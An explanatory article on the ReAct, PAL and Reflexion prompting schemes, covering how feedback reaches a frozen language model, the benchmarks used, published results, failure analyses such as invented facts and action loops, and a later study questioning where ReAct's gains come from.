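# ReAct, PAL and Reflexion: how three prompting schemes use feedback, and where they fail

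## How a language model can receive feedback without retraining

ReAct, PAL and Reflexion are methods for connecting a language model to something outside it, such as a search tool or a program interpreter, without changing the model. They appeared between October 2022 and March 2023. All three are prompting schemes, which means they work through the text that the model reads and writes. ReAct and Reflexion return information to the model during an attempt or between attempts, but PAL in its published form does not.

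Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A decoding rule picks one token, which is added to the passage, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers learned in training, and on its context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Retraining changes the weights, but it takes data and a lot of computation. A frozen model's weights do not change while the scheme runs, so apart from the decoding rule, only the context can change. Feedback to a frozen model therefore has to arrive as text, such as a search result or a note about what went wrong last time.

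### Exemplars and chains of thought

The simplest thing to put in the context is a set of exemplars, worked examples that show the model what to do. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the model with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new question. The weights stayed fixed, and larger models benefited more from the examples. The standard name for this is in-context learning (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, 2024). The word "learning" can mislead, since the effect lasts only while the examples are in the context.

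*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added worked steps to the exemplars. One exemplar asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first works out that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The next question asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary exemplar, the model answered 27. After the worked one, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is right.

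Two control experiments tested why writing out the reasoning before the answer helps. In one, the model wrote a dot for each character in the equation the problem needed, then gave its answer. In the other, it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. Both did about as well as ordinary prompting. So extra computation alone does not seem to explain the gain, and the steps have to be in the context before the answer. The gain also appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (weights) or more, while smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense.

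### Two faults

A chain of thought contains no outside information, and it can include invented facts, often called hallucinations, or arithmetic errors. Suppose the question is how many years after the Eiffel Tower the Empire State Building opened. The dates are 1889 and 1931, so the answer is 42. A chain with an invented fact might give the second date as 1935, subtract correctly and arrive at 46. Another chain might have both dates right and set up the correct subtraction, but write 1931 − 1889 = 52. A reader could not detect either error from the wording alone.

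Researchers have found both faults by reading failed chains by hand. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) labelled 50 wrong chain-of-thought answers to questions about Wikipedia topics and attributed 56% of them to invented facts or reasoning. Of 50 correct answers, 14% also relied on inventions. On school mathematics, Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong chains and judged 46% almost correct, with only a minor error such as a miscalculation, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. A calculator could have fixed only the miscalculations, so it would have repaired fewer than 46% of the failures.

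Once a wrong token is in the context, everything after it builds on it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted that a model often cannot recover from one bad step in a mathematical solution. They partly fixed the arithmetic by training their models to mark calculations in a special notation so that a calculator could fill in the results, but this required changing the weights.

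### Voting among several answers

Repeated sampling is also a remedy, and it needs neither retraining nor outside help. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives essentially one answer per question. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts those probabilities. At 0 this is greedy decoding, and higher values give less likely tokens more of a chance. Sampling repeatedly from the same model and context produces different chains of reasoning, and often different answers.

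Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains per question, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. With PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. This method, called self-consistency, can work even when most chains are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose correct answer is still the most common because its wrong answers are scattered. Out of 40 chains, 12 might reach the correct answer, 42, while the other 28 are spread over a dozen different numbers.

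The vote fails when most chains make the same error. If most chains date the Empire State Building to 1935, the vote returns the wrong answer, 46, however many chains are sampled. The published results roughly fit this. On questions that needed facts about Wikipedia topics, Yao and colleagues found that a vote over 21 chains raised the same model's accuracy only from 29.4% to 33.4%. The smaller number of chains probably does not fully explain this, because Wang and colleagues sampled 40 and also saw smaller gains on commonsense questions, of 1.7 points on one benchmark and 6.3 on another.

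Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the chain, adjusted for length. This made no real difference (74.1% with weighting, 74.4% without) because the probabilities were all close together, so they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. That is a reason to look for a signal elsewhere, and to compare other schemes against self-consistency, since any scheme that calls the model many times should beat a plain vote that uses as much compute.

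### The three schemes

A group at Princeton and Google released ReAct, the first of the three schemes, in October 2022. ReAct alternates thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is text the model writes for itself, an action is a command it writes for a tool or environment to carry out, and an observation is the text the tool or environment returns. Each observation enters the context before the model writes anything more, so the model can receive outside information repeatedly within a single attempt. In the Wikipedia experiments, a search returned the first five sentences of the page the model had named. For the question about the two buildings, the model could search for the Empire State Building and read the date, but it would still have to do the subtraction itself.

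A month later, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) addressed the other fault. In PAL, short for "program-aided language models", the model writes a program and an interpreter computes the answer. As published, PAL returns nothing to the model. The program runs once, after the model has finished writing, and its output is the final answer. Gao and colleagues note that the program could be run piece by piece, with each result fed back to the model, but they chose a single run for simplicity. PAL still belongs with ReAct and Reflexion because it moves part of the work to a tool whose arithmetic is reliable. However, it doesn't protect against invented facts. If the model writes the invented 1935 into its program, the program will print 46 every time it runs.

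In March 2023, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) placed the feedback between attempts. An evaluator, which may be a test suite, a rule, a stored correct answer or another model, judges each complete attempt. If the attempt failed, the model writes a lesson, called a reflection, and reads it at the start of the next try. The evaluator may report only that the attempt failed. The model supplies the explanation, so the quality of the explanation depends on the model. A ReAct agent can make the attempts, as it does in several of the paper's experiments.

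### The benchmarks

Seven sets of test problems recur in the experiments on these schemes, and two of them draw on Wikipedia. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote, most of which require facts from two articles. One question identifies a musician only by his later band and the date of his death, and asks for his earlier band. Answers are usually scored by exact match with a stored answer, so correct answers can be marked wrong. More than a quarter of the failures that Yao and colleagues labelled by hand were correct answers worded differently from the stored one. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. The task is to label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, so guessing scores about 33% on the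 balanced test set.

ALFWorld and WebShop test sequences of actions. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) consists of text games set in a simulated house, with six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The usual test uses 134 games in rooms that do not occur in the training games. When an action fails, the game typically replies "Nothing happens" without giving a reason, so the agent can get very little feedback. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a mock shopping site with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. (Shunyu Yao is the first author of both this paper and ReAct, and a co-author of Reflexion.) An agent searches, clicks and buys, and its score depends on how many of the requested attributes, options and price limits the purchase meets. A purchase succeeds if it meets all of them, which human experts managed 59.6%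 of the time.

GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems on which voting did well. Cobbe and colleagues collected 8,500 of them and set aside about 1,000 for testing. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6.

The last two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short Python programming tasks described in ordinary language. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on a given input and checks the result. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP.

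The usual score on both is pass@1, the share of problems solved by the single solution submitted. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of *k* solutions passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating *n* solutions, counting the *c* that pass, and computing 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* solutions chosen at random are all wrong, and with *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample and 70.2% when any of 100 could count. If a scheme consults the official tests between tries, its score is not pass@1, because it has submitted more than one solution. The tests are also incomplete. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that an enlarged set of tests for HumanEval lowered pass@1 by as much as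 19.3%.

### How to read the original scores

Researchers still use some of these benchmarks. *KGCaRe* (2026) evaluates on 500 HotpotQA questions, and *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses ALFWorld. However, newer models have long surpassed those in the original experiments. ReAct's main results come from PaLM-540B, PAL's from Codex, and Reflexion's from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

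PAL reached 72.0% on GSM8K with one program per problem and 80.4% with a vote over 40 programs. In December 2023, *TinyGSM* reported 81.5% from a model of 1.3 billion parameters, specially trained for such problems and paired with a second model that judges its answers. The absolute scores in the original papers soon became outdated. The comparisons within those papers have stayed more useful, because they test different prompts on the same model and so give some evidence of how the schemes work. However, a stronger model may no longer make the mistakes that a given scheme was meant to catch.

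## ReAct: alternating thoughts, actions and observations

Several systems before ReAct used language models to choose actions, but the models did not write out their reasoning as in a chain of thought. Yao and colleagues describe ReAct in the standard terms for an agent, changing only the set of moves it can make.

### What a thought changes

At each step *t*, an agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and chooses an action *a*ₜ from a set *A*. Its context is everything that has happened so far:

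*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

A policy, written π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), gives the probability of each action in that context. Many agents learn their policy by training on the task, but in ReAct the frozen model is the policy. The model also reads a prompt and a goal, which this notation leaves out. *ReAcTree* (2025), a later extension of ReAct, adds them, writing the policy as *p*(· | *P*, *g*, *c*ₜ), where *P* is the prompt with its exemplars and *g* is the goal. Only *c*ₜ changes during an attempt.

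ReAct enlarges the set of actions from *A* to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language (any text). A thought *â*ₜ is an action from *L*. Writing a thought only adds it to the context, so *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), while an ordinary action also adds a new observation. A thought can therefore help with the task only by making better actions more likely later.

Learning a policy over all possible text from scratch would be very hard. ReAct avoids this by using a model that can already write fluently and showing it a few complete trajectories as examples. Yao and colleagues wrote these by hand, typing their thoughts alongside the actions they took.

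### One question, step by step

To answer questions using Wikipedia, the model had three actions. *Search* returns the opening sentences of a named page or, if there is no such page, up to five similar titles. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the current page that contains a given phrase, like the find function in a browser. *Finish* submits an answer and ends the attempt. Yao and colleagues chose this weak retrieval system over much better ones so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

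One of ReAct's six HotpotQA exemplars starts with a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. The search returns a sentence that doesn't mention an eastern sector. The next thought records this, and a lookup of "eastern sector" returns a sentence saying that it extends into the High Plains.

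The next search, for "High Plains", is a minor failure because the page only explains that the name refers to two different regions. In its next thought, the model picks the one in the United States. A search for that page returns a sentence saying the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the model would finish with that range as its answer.

A chain of thought alone couldn't have led to the second search. Nobody could have planned for the ambiguous page, and the correction depended on text that entered the context partway through the attempt.

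Yao and colleagues made the prompts for the baseline methods by removing parts of the same trajectories, so the example questions are the same in every comparison. Removing the actions and observations leaves an ordinary chain of thought, removing the thoughts leaves a list of searches and results (which they call "Act"), and removing all three leaves only the question and answer.

### Dense and sparse thoughts

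In the question-answering prompts, a thought comes before every action. Each attempt has at most seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, and nearly every step requires interpreting what the last search returned.

An ALFWorld household game can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert policy may need more than 50 steps to finish it. Most of those steps are routine, so the exemplars include thoughts only where they help to break the goal into parts, note that a part is complete, choose the next part, or guess where an object might be. During a game, thoughts appear wherever the model generates them, not at fixed steps.

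In one game, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent began with two thoughts, a plan and a list of likely places. It then visited eleven places without writing another thought until it saw a knife. Further thoughts marked the moves from finding the knife to cleaning it and from cleaning it to putting it down. (The agent was also a little lucky. Six of the cabinets and drawers it visited were closed, and it opened none of them.)

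### Results on questions and claims

PaLM-540B scored as follows in Yao and colleagues' experiments, with six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for FEVER.

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
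| ReAct, falling back on self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best trained systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points below chain-of-thought and also below the prompt that asked for an answer with no reasoning, so access to Wikipedia did not help overall. The gap with chain-of-thought is small, though, and the choice of questions can change ReAct's score by about two points, since it scored 29.4% with the same model in a separate test on 500 random questions.

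ReAct did better on FEVER, where it beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because a true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail, such as a film's release year, which the model can check with one search.

The best results came from combining ReAct with self-consistency. In one version, the model uses ReAct first and switches to a vote among chains of thought if it has not answered within the step limit. Reaching the limit is a sensible signal to switch, because fewer than 1% of the correct HotpotQA trajectories used all seven steps. The other version starts with the vote and switches to ReAct if the most common answer appears in fewer than half of the chains.

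The 35.1% on HotpotQA is 7.7 points higher than ReAct alone but only 1.7 points higher than voting alone, so most of the improvement over ReAct came from voting. On FEVER, the better combination scored 4.2 points higher than voting alone, which is stronger evidence that searching and voting correct different mistakes.

### Results in games and shopping

ReAct's best-known result is on ALFWorld, where it succeeded in 71% of games. The version without thoughts succeeded in 45%, and BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, succeeded in 37%. The paper's abstract reports ReAct's lead over BUTLER as an absolute improvement of 34%.

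ReAct's 71% is the best result from six prompts, as measured on the test games themselves, and BUTLER's 37% is the best of eight runs. Yao and colleagues made the six prompts by writing three exemplars for each type of task and using them two at a time, in every order. ReAct averaged 57% over the six prompts, and its worst result was 48%. In their summary on Google's research blog, Yao and colleagues give 71%, 45% and 37% without mentioning that each is the best of several results.

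ReAct still leads after this correction, since its worst prompt beat the best result for either competitor. But 57% is the better estimate of what a typical prompt would achieve, and it is 20 points above BUTLER's best run. BUTLER was also not the strongest trained agent available. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues mention a fine-tuned GPT-2 that did much better, but they left it out because its developers had trained it on all the task types together.

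The comparison with the actions-only prompt is more informative because both prompts used the same model and example games. Adding thoughts raised the success rate by 33% to 90% in relative terms, and by 62% on average. ReAct averaged 57%, which implies that the actions-only version averaged roughly 35%. These tests don't show which property of the thoughts was responsible for the improvement. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes ReAct's performance to close similarity between the exemplars and the test tasks.

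On WebShop, ReAct made a fully correct purchase for 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 29.1% for an agent trained by imitation. Human experts did so for 59.6%. Adding thoughts improved the average score less, from 62.3 to 66.6; this score gives credit for partly correct purchases.

One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. The actions-only agent bought the first item in the results, a strawberry banana snack for $85. ReAct compared three items in a thought, opened the third and bought exactly what the request described. Its last thought mentioned a pack of 6, but it then clicked on the pack of 16. A thought makes some actions more likely, but the next action doesn't have to match it.

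The results also varied with the model. *ReAct Prompting*, the code page that accompanies the paper, reports that GPT-3 scored higher than PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%) but lower on WebShop (35.8% against 40%) and FEVER (54% against 62.2%). Yao and colleagues had picked the prompts using PaLM's results, not GPT-3's. Since GPT-3 still did well on ALFWorld, PaLM's score there was probably not due entirely to a lucky choice of prompt.

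ReAct remains a competitive baseline for household tasks. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) compared it with two systems that plan explicitly, using symbols or estimates of the unseen state of the world. ReAct completed 45% of the tasks, while the other two completed 32% and 33%. ReAct's score dropped to 37% on a measure that accounts for wasted actions.

### Thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue

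The closest earlier system was Inner Monologue, a 2022 method for controlling robots in which the model receives text about the state of its surroundings and what it still has to do. To test whether thoughts limited to this kind of information would work as well as ReAct's, Yao and colleagues rewrote the thoughts in the ALFWorld exemplars so that each one only broke down the current goal or stated the current subgoal. The new thoughts left out when a subgoal was complete, which one came next, and any commonsense reasoning about where an object might be.

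With these exemplars, the best of six prompts reached 53%, compared with 71% for ReAct's best. The averages were closer, at 48% and 57%. The restricted version did better on tasks that involved cleaning an object, averaging 59% to ReAct's 39%.

In the knife game, the restricted agent wrote that it needed to find "a clean knife". It picked up a dirty one, put it on the countertop without washing it, and then tried to put it down five more times. Yao and colleagues suggest that the wording led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

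The test supports the view that the content of thoughts matters, but the restricted exemplars are also very repetitive. In one, the sentence "First I need to find a lettuce" is repeated before four actions in a row. A model that continues the patterns in its context could learn from this to repeat itself, so some of the nine-point difference in averages may be due to the repetition and not the missing kinds of thought.

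### How the attempts failed

To find out why ReAct and chain-of-thought scored so similarly on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect ReAct trajectories by hand, as they had done with the chains of thought. These were the causes of failure:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
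| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answer, worded differently | 29% | 28% |

These are shares of the failures, so multiplying them by each method's failure rate gives a rough estimate for all questions. Chain-of-thought failed on about 40% of questions because it invented facts, while ReAct almost never failed for that reason. However, reasoning errors made ReAct fail on about 34% of questions, compared with 11% for chain-of-thought, and useless searches made it fail on another 17%. The extra reasoning errors and the useless searches add up to about 40% of questions, which offsets what ReAct gained by rarely inventing facts. With only 50 trajectories in each group, the close match is partly luck, but it explains how two methods with such different weaknesses could get nearly the same score.

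Yao and colleagues think that the fixed alternation of thoughts, actions and observations makes the model's reasoning less flexible. In one failed attempt, the model had to find the middle name of an actress who appeared with nine named members of the cast of *Hairspray*. It planned to search for all nine, one at a time, but with a limit of seven steps it could not have finished even if every search had worked.

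ReAct can still invent facts despite the 0%. Among correct answers, 6% of ReAct's relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% of chain-of-thought's. For one question, the model had to decide which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. Its search for *San Marco* returned a district of Venice, and its search for *About Time* returned nothing. The model then wrote that *About Time* was a 2013 film and concluded that *San Marco* came first, which was correct but not supported by any of the retrieved text. An observation can correct the model only if it contains the relevant fact, and when a search returns nothing, the model may write what it would have written without searching.

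Invented thoughts also caused failures outside HotpotQA. In one ALFWorld game, a false statement in a thought misled the agent. A person deleted that sentence and added hints to a later thought, and the model then completed the task. This single example shows that changing a thought can change the actions that follow. Observations, including any hostile text that a tool returns, can influence actions in the same way.

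### Why agents get stuck in loops

A frequent error specific to ReAct was looping, in which the model repeats the same thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues counted loops as reasoning errors and did not report how many there were. The agent without thoughts also looped in the knife game. It picked up the knife and tried to clean it without first going to the sink, and the game printed "Nothing happens." It then walked to another countertop, tried to take a second knife, went back to where it had found the first, tried to take that one again, and returned to make the same failed attempt at cleaning. The printed trajectory contains this six-command cycle three times.

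The structure of the context helps to explain this. Suppose an action *a* returns an uninformative observation *o*. After three failed attempts, the context is (*c*, *a*, *o*, *a*, *o*, *a*, *o*). The new text contains no hint about what else to try, and the most obvious continuation of its pattern is *a*.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this tendency in ordinary text. They repeated a sentence in the context of a 750-million-parameter model and recorded the probability of each token in the next copy. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off, and they rose faster for sentences with a higher initial probability. Greedy decoding produces high-probability sentences, and it never picks a less likely token that might break the pattern. Yao and colleagues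 used greedy decoding and suspected it caused ReAct's loops.

An agent's context differs from ordinary text because it often includes an error message, which ought to discourage repetition. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether it does. For a call *a* that fails in context *C* and returns the message *o*, Gumaan calculated

*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

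*G* is positive if recording the failure makes the model less likely to write the same call again. It was negative for all six models in the study. When the models chose among four calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The failed call still became much more likely, and its presence in the context accounted for 83% of the total effect. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not help. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. All six models were very small, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family.

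Deleting a call from an agent's record can make the agent more likely to repeat it, which is a reason to keep failed actions in the record. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, at 300 points partway through tasks. They sampled the agent's next action with and without the record of its latest completed call. The agent repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

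The two results can be reconciled because the failed calls came from different sources. Gumaan made them by altering correct calls, so the models were unlikely to write them until they appeared in the context. Chen and colleagues used calls that the agent had chosen itself. Without the record, the agent was in much the same situation as before and often made the same choice. Gumaan's small models did this too, and deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. A recorded action gives the model something to copy, but it may also be the only sign that the agent has already tried that action.

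Loops are still common in recent agents. Chen and colleagues counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier call and got the same observation. By this measure, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks on the CodeGym benchmark when it could read its full history, and in 57.3% when it had to work from summaries of older steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used a stricter definition, three or more identical calls in a row, and found loops in 12.4% of runs for one model and 28.9% for another.

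Runs with loops fail more often. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of looping runs failed, against 33.4% of the rest. But hard tasks could cause both. When they trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The same training raised the success rate of a model four times the size from 37.7% to 44.8%. The smaller model, at least, seems to have looped mostly because it couldn't find a useful next step.

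### Fine-tuning smaller models

A model prompted with ReAct has to learn both how to reason and how to use the tools from a handful of examples. Smaller models did this poorly. When Yao and colleagues prompted versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters on HotpotQA, ReAct performed worst of four methods, behind answer-only prompting, chain-of-thought and actions without thoughts.

The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller models, which means continuing their training on examples of the task. For ReAct, the examples were 3,000 trajectories with correct answers that PaLM-540B had produced using ReAct prompting. The other three methods received equivalent training data. After fine-tuning, ReAct performed best of the four. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model fine-tuned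 with ReAct beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

Yao and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on ReAct trajectories learns how to look facts up, while one trained to answer directly or through a chain of thought mostly learns facts about the training questions. Those facts, some of them invented, are little use for new questions. The training results fit this explanation, since ReAct and the actions-only method generally kept improving with more training steps, while the two methods without search soon got worse.

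This experiment goes beyond prompting because it changes the model's weights, although they are frozen again when the model answers questions. It also uses stored correct answers to select the training trajectories. Still, it shows that ReAct's poor results with small models were not inherent to the format. *FireAct* (2023) extended the idea by fine-tuning smaller models on trajectories from several tasks and prompting methods. The resulting agents no longer needed exemplars in their prompts, which made them cheaper to run.

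## Does ReAct's gain come from the interleaved thoughts?

The thoughts in Yao and colleagues' ALFWorld exemplars could have helped PaLM because of their content or because each one follows the latest observations. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (May 2024), Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University tested both possibilities by altering the exemplars. They conclude that neither the content nor the timing of the thoughts matters much and that ReAct works because its exemplars closely resemble the test tasks, but their results support only part of this.

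### How the exemplars changed

The experiments started from Yao and colleagues' setup, with greedy decoding and two exemplars of the same task type as the game. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played all 134 test games. GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60, ten of each task type, because of the cost.

In one exemplar, the agent has to find an apple and put it on a side table. The original has a thought at the start that lists likely places, and more thoughts when the agent finds the apple and has to decide what to do next. Verma and colleagues combined all of these into a single thought at the start. The agent can't know at that point where the apple is, so they changed "Now I find" to "Once I find". In a more general version, they also replaced the apple and the side table with "the object" and "the desired location".

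Other prompts changed what the thoughts contained. In the placebo version, every thought told the agent to take a deep breath and work step by step. Another version reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. In the hindsight version, the researchers added two actions that fail, such as putting down the apple before picking it up, and followed each with an explanation of why nothing had happened. A related prompt included the failed actions without the explanations and, as printed in the appendix, contains no thoughts.

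The remaining changes affected the exemplar tasks. One prompt used synonyms for objects and places, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet". Others took one or both exemplars from a different type of task. These were the success rates, in percent:

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts gathered at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
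| Gathered, objects and places unnamed | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed actions, not explained | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained in hindsight | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One exemplar from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both exemplars from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

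### Timing and content

With 60 games, a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60)). The margin on the difference between two such rates is about 18 points, if we treat the two runs as independent. Claude Opus's fall from 56.6% to 50% when the thoughts moved to the start is a difference of four games, which is very little evidence of a real effect. GPT-4's rise from 23.3% to 43.3% is slightly larger than its margin of about 16 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rise from 27.6% to 46.6% is the most reliable result, because that model played 134 games and the margin is only about 11 points.

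So the study gives good evidence that interleaving wasn't necessary for the GPT models on ALFWorld, and that it may have made them worse. The evidence on whether the content of the thoughts matters is more mixed. Placebo thoughts made little difference to either GPT-3.5 model, and GPT-4's 13-point rise was within its margin of error. But the placebo thoughts cut Claude Opus from 56.6% to 30%, a loss of 16 games out of 60, well outside the margin of error. Hindsight explanations also lowered it to 30%.

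Verma and colleagues mention that Claude Opus did worse with the placebo, but they still conclude that the content of the thoughts is not the source of ReAct's performance. That conclusion doesn't fit Opus, the model that did best with the original prompt. Replacing the thoughts could do little harm to a model if they weren't helping it, and they seem not to have helped at least some of the GPT models.

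### A test without any thoughts

The 2024 study didn't include an actions-only prompt for comparison. The same three researchers added one in the version they published a year later. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, give these ALFWorld success rates:

| Model | No thoughts (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 |
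| GPT-4, later version | 70.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 |

(The ReAct score for GPT-3.5-Instruct is six points higher than in 2024, although the model's scores with the altered exemplars are the same. This shrinks its gain from gathering the thoughts to 11 points, which is about the margin of error.)

Only the difference for GPT-4 is larger than chance would easily explain, and it is a serious problem for ReAct. GPT-4 completed 42 of 60 games without thoughts and 16 with them. It completed 60% with the prompt that had failed actions and no thoughts, but only 36.6% with the placebo and 40% with the thoughts gathered at the start. Thoughts in the exemplars hurt GPT-4's performance almost regardless of what they contained.

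One printed example suggests how this can happen. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent, holding the pencil, wrote that the first shelf was empty, so it needed to find another. It then rejected the second shelf because it held a mug, and after many more thoughts it failed. The agent succeeded with a single plan at the start. Each additional thought is another chance for the agent to write something false and then act on it.

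Formatting errors may also explain part of the loss. Bhambri and colleagues report that GPT-4o failed every ALFWorld game with every prompt because it wrote justifications where the game required a command. They chose not to write a more forgiving parser, since the other models hadn't had one. The Claude models also scored zero until the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. The scores therefore depend on how well a model follows the game's format, in addition to how well it chooses actions.

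The published version also covers WebShop, but every prompt did so badly there that the comparison is hard to use. ReAct succeeded on 1% to 7% of requests, depending on the model, compared with 40% in Yao and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 50 requests each, so GPT-4's success rates of 8% without thoughts and 4% with them represent just four and two purchases. The confidence intervals in the appendix match a sample of about 100 for every model, so they are too narrow for the samples of 50.

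### How much the exemplars have to match

The largest drop in both versions, to between 0% and 6.6%, came when both exemplars were from another type of task. Verma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models retrieve and imitate what is in the context and do not reason. A simpler explanation for much of the drop is that the prompt didn't list the game's commands. It contained only an instruction to interact with a household to solve a task, followed by the exemplars.

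When the task was to clean something, the model saw two exemplars about cooling, and when the task was to heat something, it saw two about putting an object somewhere. In five of the six pairings, including these two, the exemplars don't contain the command that the task needs. The model had to guess the wording, and the game typically responds to a wrong guess with "Nothing happens," so a model could fail this test even if it knew what steps the task required.

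When one exemplar came from the right task, the prompt again included the command. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Opus then did about as well as with the original prompt, but GPT-3.5-Instruct still fell from 44.7% to 17.9%. With six exemplars, one for each type of task, the three models that could fit the prompt into their context also scored near their original level.

Two smaller tests on GPT-3.5-Instruct are better evidence for the authors' view, because the exemplars contained every command the model needed. Success at putting two objects somewhere fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed an agent doing this with one object. Success at putting one object somewhere fell from 18% to 0% when the exemplars showed an agent heating an object first. Each task type has only about 20 games, but the first drop is large enough to show that this model depended on exemplars that closely matched its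 task.

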